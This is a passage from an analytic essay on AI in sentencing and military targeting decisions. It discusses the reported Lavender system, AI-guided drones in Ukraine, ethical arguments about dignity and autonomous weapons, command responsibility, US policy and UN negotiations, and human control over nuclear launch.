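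A judge may sentence people every week for 20 years, so she has more to gain than a juror from relief from blame, but also more skill to lose. The Kentucky results suggest that this relief sometimes helps defendants, because a judge who fears bad press may jail people she would otherwise release. A recommendation that gives her the confidence to release a harmless defendant helps him, even if she follows it partly to protect herself.

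How a machine trial would affect defendants depends largely on what it replaces. A man who can't afford bail may plead guilty to a crime he did not commit because waiting for trial would keep him in jail longer than the plea deal would. He might welcome a machine trial within a week. But prosecutors could then threaten a heavier sentence for anyone who insisted on a human jury, as they can now for anyone who refuses a plea bargain. A right to a human decision that defendants can waive gives them little protection if the state can punish them for using it.

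Crime victims need accuracy too, since a wrongful conviction leaves the real offender free. Many also want someone in authority to take what happened to them seriously. In the mock trial, the boy said he would have tried to run if Justus had not been standing behind him. A human judge who acquitted Justus could tell the boy that she believed he was frightened, and explain why his fear did not prove what Justus intended. A chatbot could produce the same words, and the boy might find some comfort in them, but on Susienka's account he would still lack a person who had believed him.

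## Military command and decisions to kill

A man whom an army plans to kill usually doesn't know that anyone is considering his case, so he can't hear the evidence or appeal as a defendant can. Nobody can reopen the case after he is dead. He has no right to a hearing like Marsh's, because soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters without a trial. But the law of war limits whom they may kill and how much harm they may do to civilians. Officers have to apply those limits before anyone fires, and software can now help them at every stage.

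### From phone records to a missile

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war. They conclude that no single person makes the moral decision. Six of the later stages are enough to show where software is used.

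Suppose an army wants to kill the people who carry weapons for an armed group. Samir, a delivery driver, uses a second-hand phone that once belonged to one of them.

| Stage | What software can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Compare Samir's calls and journeys with those of known couriers | Whom to count as a "courier" in the examples |
| Nomination | Put him on a list of likely couriers | How sure to be before proposing to kill him |
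| Legal review | Find the relevant rules and earlier cases | Whether doubt about who he is protects him as a civilian |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Predict how many people a bomb would kill in his building | Whether the estimate is good enough to act on |
| Approval | Rank the targets and suggest a weapon and a time | Whether killing him justifies the expected civilian deaths |
| Strike | Track him and guide the missile | Whether to call off the attack, for example if children arrive |

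The law forbids a commander to approve a strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it doesn't say how to weigh killing an enemy courier against killing his neighbour. Van Diggelen and colleagues repeat a US colonel's example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and families may be inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. Each option puts different people at risk, and the legal principles give little help in choosing between them.

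The timing of a decision also affects how good it can be. A commander who approves the strike on Samir a day ahead has time to think, but doesn't know who will be in the building. The crew can see who is there, but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance, while letting people change the plan at the last minute.

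### Advice about targets and weapons that select them

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. A system that puts Samir's name on a list is decision support rather than an autonomous weapon, however heavily the commander relies on it. A remotely piloted drone isn't autonomous either, even if software helps navigate it.

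Wood and Rebera illustrate the difference with recognition software that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If the software only advises a guard, he can look at the video, see that the man has no weapon and do nothing. If the software controls a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, the mistake may kill the man, and the weapon may be out of radio range of anyone who could stop it.

There are cases in between. Someone who fires a guided torpedo at a particular ship has already decided to attack that ship, but someone who programs an unmanned vessel to attack any "threat" leaves its software to determine what counts as one. The American categories are also in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

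A system's autonomy is a poor guide to how much moral judgment an army has given up. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles fits the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon, but few people object to it, because it fires at missiles, not people. A computer-generated list of thousands of men as suggested targets is only advice, but it can determine who is killed if officers approve the names without checking them.

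### Lavender

Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *"Lavender"* (2024), an investigation published by the Israeli magazine +972 and the news site Local Call. They said that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, the army relied heavily on a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. The system rated how likely people were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad and, by the officers' account, marked as many as 37,000 as suspected members. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, and sources said the main check was whether the target was a man.

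The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. If the sample was representative, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000. It could mistake police officers, relatives of fighters, or someone like Samir, whose phone used to belong to a fighter, for fighters. Two of the officers said the army at first allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

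Abraham's sources described a crude way of estimating those deaths. If the army thought half the people in a neighbourhood had left, the software counted a house that normally held ten people as holding five. But a family has usually either stayed or gone. A building with 30 residents would count as 15, within the reported limit, although a strike might kill all 30. The Robodebt software made a similar mistake when it averaged people's incomes.

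The army denied most of this. In a statement that the Guardian published, it said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts must independently check each target against the legal definition. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

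No independent investigator has settled which account is right. Abraham's sources were few and anonymous, and the army has an interest in denying what they said. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because officers with dozens of names to review can skip an independent check that official rules require. Records of how long each review took and how many names officers rejected would show whether they skipped it.

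A separate New York Times investigation in December 2024 reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law. If the report is right, people set the limit on civilian deaths, as officials set the cut-off in Marsh's case. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) classifies Lavender as decision support and warns against confusing it with weapons that attack without human intervention.

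### Ukraine and Iran

The best evidence of a weapon that selected its own target comes from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which recounts a New York Times investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that operators launched the drone towards the station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called these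 the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

The physical evidence is unusually good because the drone's computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software was meant to attack. The investigators and officials were all on the Ukrainian side, though Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computers. But the three people died because the drone hit a building on the way to its target, not because the software selected them, and a remotely piloted drone might have hit the building too. People had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and that decision endangered bystanders whether a pilot or a program chose the tank.

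Ukraine has used such weapons too. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Armies use these weapons because an enemy can jam the radio link to a pilot, and because a large swarm would need more pilots than any army has. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that outsiders often can't tell how much a person controlled a particular attack.

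American forces used AI tools from Anthropic in operations against Iran, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The report doesn't describe what the tools contributed to any strike. It also mentions a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but Bloomberg doesn't link AI to the deaths, so they shouldn't count as evidence about AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

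### Blame, detachment and moral injury

Devitt (2022), in *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, describes three kinds of soldiers who wrongly harm civilians. "Bad apples" do it deliberately, and "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions. "Cooked apples" are decent people whose army has put them in situations where they can't make good decisions. Devitt thinks AI will produce more cooked apples. By her standard, an officer who has 20 seconds to decide on each name may know too little to deserve blame for a mistake.

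Devitt expects the public to punish that officer after a disaster anyway, which would make her role a moral crumple zone. The fault may lie much earlier, in the software's development. If engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on schools and hospitals, the software will be better at finding what to attack than what to protect. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies treat many civilian deaths as accidents or as the work of a few bad soldiers, even though their own rules and procedures made those deaths likely.

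An officer can also become detached from the killing. One of Abraham's sources, who had lost people in the attacks of 7 October 2023, said of Lavender, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." He meant this partly as praise, because he trusted a statistical system more than a grieving soldier. But if killing feels easier, an officer has less reason to check whether Samir is the right man.

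Other people are not detached enough from these decisions to avoid moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something they believe to be wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who worked with Vietnam veterans, thought that moral injury involved betrayal by someone in authority. An officer who learned that she had approved a strike on the wrong family could be distressed by what she had done. If the army then blamed her for a fault in its software, it would also have betrayed her.

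Most of the relevant evidence comes from drone crews. In a 2013 study, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and deployments, they found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses. In a 2014 survey by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3% of 1,084 American drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The researchers noted that this was below the 10–18% that others had found among troops returning from deployment, but above the rate in drone operators' medical records. Perhaps some operators hide their symptoms so that they can keep flying.

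These studies can't show how AI affects people because human crews flew the aircraft and fired the weapons. The studies also measured general psychiatric symptoms rather than moral injury, which involves guilt and shame more than fear. A drone crew may watch a man with his children for days before killing him, whereas an officer approving names from a list may never see the people on it. AI could therefore spare officers some of the distress that crews feel while making them more detached. No published study appears to have measured moral injury among people who approve an AI system's targets, and the volunteers in simulations such as Holbrook's did not actually kill anyone.

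Devitt argues her case without measurements, but she suggests ways to get evidence. Researchers could interview operators about particular decisions, using a structured format, and ask who they thought was responsible at each point. Armies could also assess targeting software as a workplace hazard, as employers do with machinery.

### Dignity and the person killed

In 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer who was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called for a halt to the development of lethal autonomous robots. He later argued that such weapons violate human dignity even if they hit only lawful targets. He believed that nobody should take a life without deliberating about it, and that a machine can't deliberate. The people it attacks, he wrote, become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". Nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing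 them, and they have nobody to appeal to.

George Orwell's account of an episode in the Spanish Civil War helps explain what Heyns thinks is missing. Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He didn't fire, because a man in that state looked too much like himself. The soldier was a lawful target, and a machine that attacked every lawful target would have killed him. Wood and Rebera similarly argue that a system may correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss reasons not to attack him.

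The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that autonomous weapons don't differ from other weapons in how they affect human dignity. A man killed by a bomb from a manned aircraft gets no more consideration than one killed by a robot. If terrorising people or treating them as mere means violates their dignity, it does so whether a person or a machine releases the bomb. Artillery crews have long fired at map references without knowing who was there. Heyns could answer that those killings violated dignity too, but he would then have to condemn much of modern warfare.

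In 2019, Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist critical of autonomous weapons, accepted that they offend against dignity in several senses, but noted that other weapons do too and that the term "dignity" is ambiguous. She advised opponents to argue also that autonomous weapons may be unable to comply with the law and may make wars more likely.

Sharkey's advice seems right for weapons in general, but Heyns has a stronger case when an army sets out to kill a particular person. An officer who has Samir's name and phone records could think about him individually, which a gunner could not do for each soldier in a trench a mile away. Choosing him from a list is more like sentencing him than like shelling a position. Heyns's argument is therefore stronger against a 20-second review of a name than against an autonomous weapon that attacks tanks, even though the review leaves a person formally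 in charge.

### Machines without fear or revenge

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks autonomous weapons could eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. It doesn't panic or take revenge for a dead friend. It may have better sensors, and it could report crimes that soldiers would cover up. People set a low standard, and Arkin claims only that robots could behave better, not perfectly.

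Arkin cites a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as others to have mistreated someone.

Stress also distorts what people see. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed that a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computers showed the plane climbing. A machine that used this data would not have concluded that the plane was diving.

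In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser argues that commanders shouldn't order soldiers to take deadly risks that achieve nothing, and that an army has a duty to use a drone instead of a manned aircraft if it can do so with no loss of effectiveness or justice. The pilot's safety could also help civilians, because a pilot who isn't being shot at can take longer to look. However, Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, and he later co-wrote the argument that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons.

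If Arkin is right, an army that refuses such weapons is also responsible for the additional civilians who die as a result. Their families might think that letting a person make each decision was a poor reason for those deaths.

A machine's lack of anger removes only some causes of civilian deaths, because the machine can still misidentify targets. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified the jets as missiles. A machine also applies whatever limits people give it, so if a commander accepts 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, it can still carry out a strike that kills 20 civilians.

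Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians. To find out, researchers would need to compare attacks on similar targets in similar places, because an army might send machines on easier missions. Independent investigators would have to count the dead, since armies may label the men they kill as fighters. The researchers would also need to measure total civilian deaths, as well as deaths per strike, because an army might launch more strikes if machines made them cheaper. If machines cut civilian deaths from two per strike to one, but the army launched 300 strikes instead of 100, total deaths would rise from 200 to 300.

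An army could first run the system alongside human crews without letting it fire, and record what the software would have attacked, including when the crew held back. Enemies would adapt, so the army would have to keep repeating the test. In Zaporizhzhia, people have already propped plastic sheets around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

Armies can get some of the benefits Arkin describes without handing the decision to software. Targeting experts quoted in NDTV's report suggest that software could check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. A warning that a building is a school would help whether or not fear or anger had affected the officer who chose the target.

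### What a commander has to know

Commanders have long been liable for some crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a narrower test, under which a commander "had reason to know" only if she had information that should have alerted her. A commander who never asked for a software system's test results might therefore be guilty under the Rome Statute's test but not under the tribunal's. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court.

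Both tests assume that a subordinate has committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the officer who approved Samir's name honestly believed it was right, she may not have committed one either. Her commander would then be guilty only of crimes he committed himself, such as intentionally attacking civilians or launching a strike he knew would do them clearly excessive harm.

When a targeting system has a known error rate, it is hard to say what the officer who relies on it knows. If the system is wrong about one name in ten and he approves 1,000 strikes, he can expect about 100 to target the wrong person, but he can't tell which. Under international law, armies must treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt, but the law doesn't specify whether a one-in-ten chance of error is enough doubt.

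According to the legal scholar Miller, whom Devitt quotes, commanders need whatever control allows them to meet their duty to prevent violations. Before using an autonomous weapon, they have to understand what it can and can't do, and may have to restrict where and for how long it operates. A commander who accepted that duty couldn't later plead that nobody had told him the error rate. This would narrow the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons, but not for faults that no reasonable test could have found.

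### American policy and the UN talks

American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon issued its main policy on them, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and updated it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase still lacks a clear definition. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

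That policy may be changing. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He also ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. In April, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The revised doctrine already envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns against over-reliance on AI and says that commanders remain responsible whatever tools they use.

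The Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter wording in June in its draft of the annual defence bill. People would have to be able to intervene or shut the weapons down, and the weapons would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to log failures and near misses. Such records could settle disputes like those over Lavender. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

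On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command was still a proposal when The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described it, with October 2027 as the target for a path to creating it. An internal memo has since set nearer deadlines, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

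No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the ordinary law of war applies to them. UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

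Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tougher limits. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, although it uses such weapons itself.

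The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would not cover Lavender, because officers approved its targets and other weapons carried out the strikes. Officers could still approve each name after a 20-second review without violating the ban.

### Nuclear launch

Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political promises, and no treaty enforces them.

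The Senate committee's draft would write part of this into American law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

A president with only minutes to respond to a reported attack would depend on the person or machine that had judged the warning to be real. In September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no authority to launch missiles, but he had to report what he thought was happening. He doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The American promise of 2022 covers work like his, because it mentions informing the president's decision. The committee's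 wording covers only the decision to launch or detonate, so it would apparently allow a machine to judge whether a warning is real.
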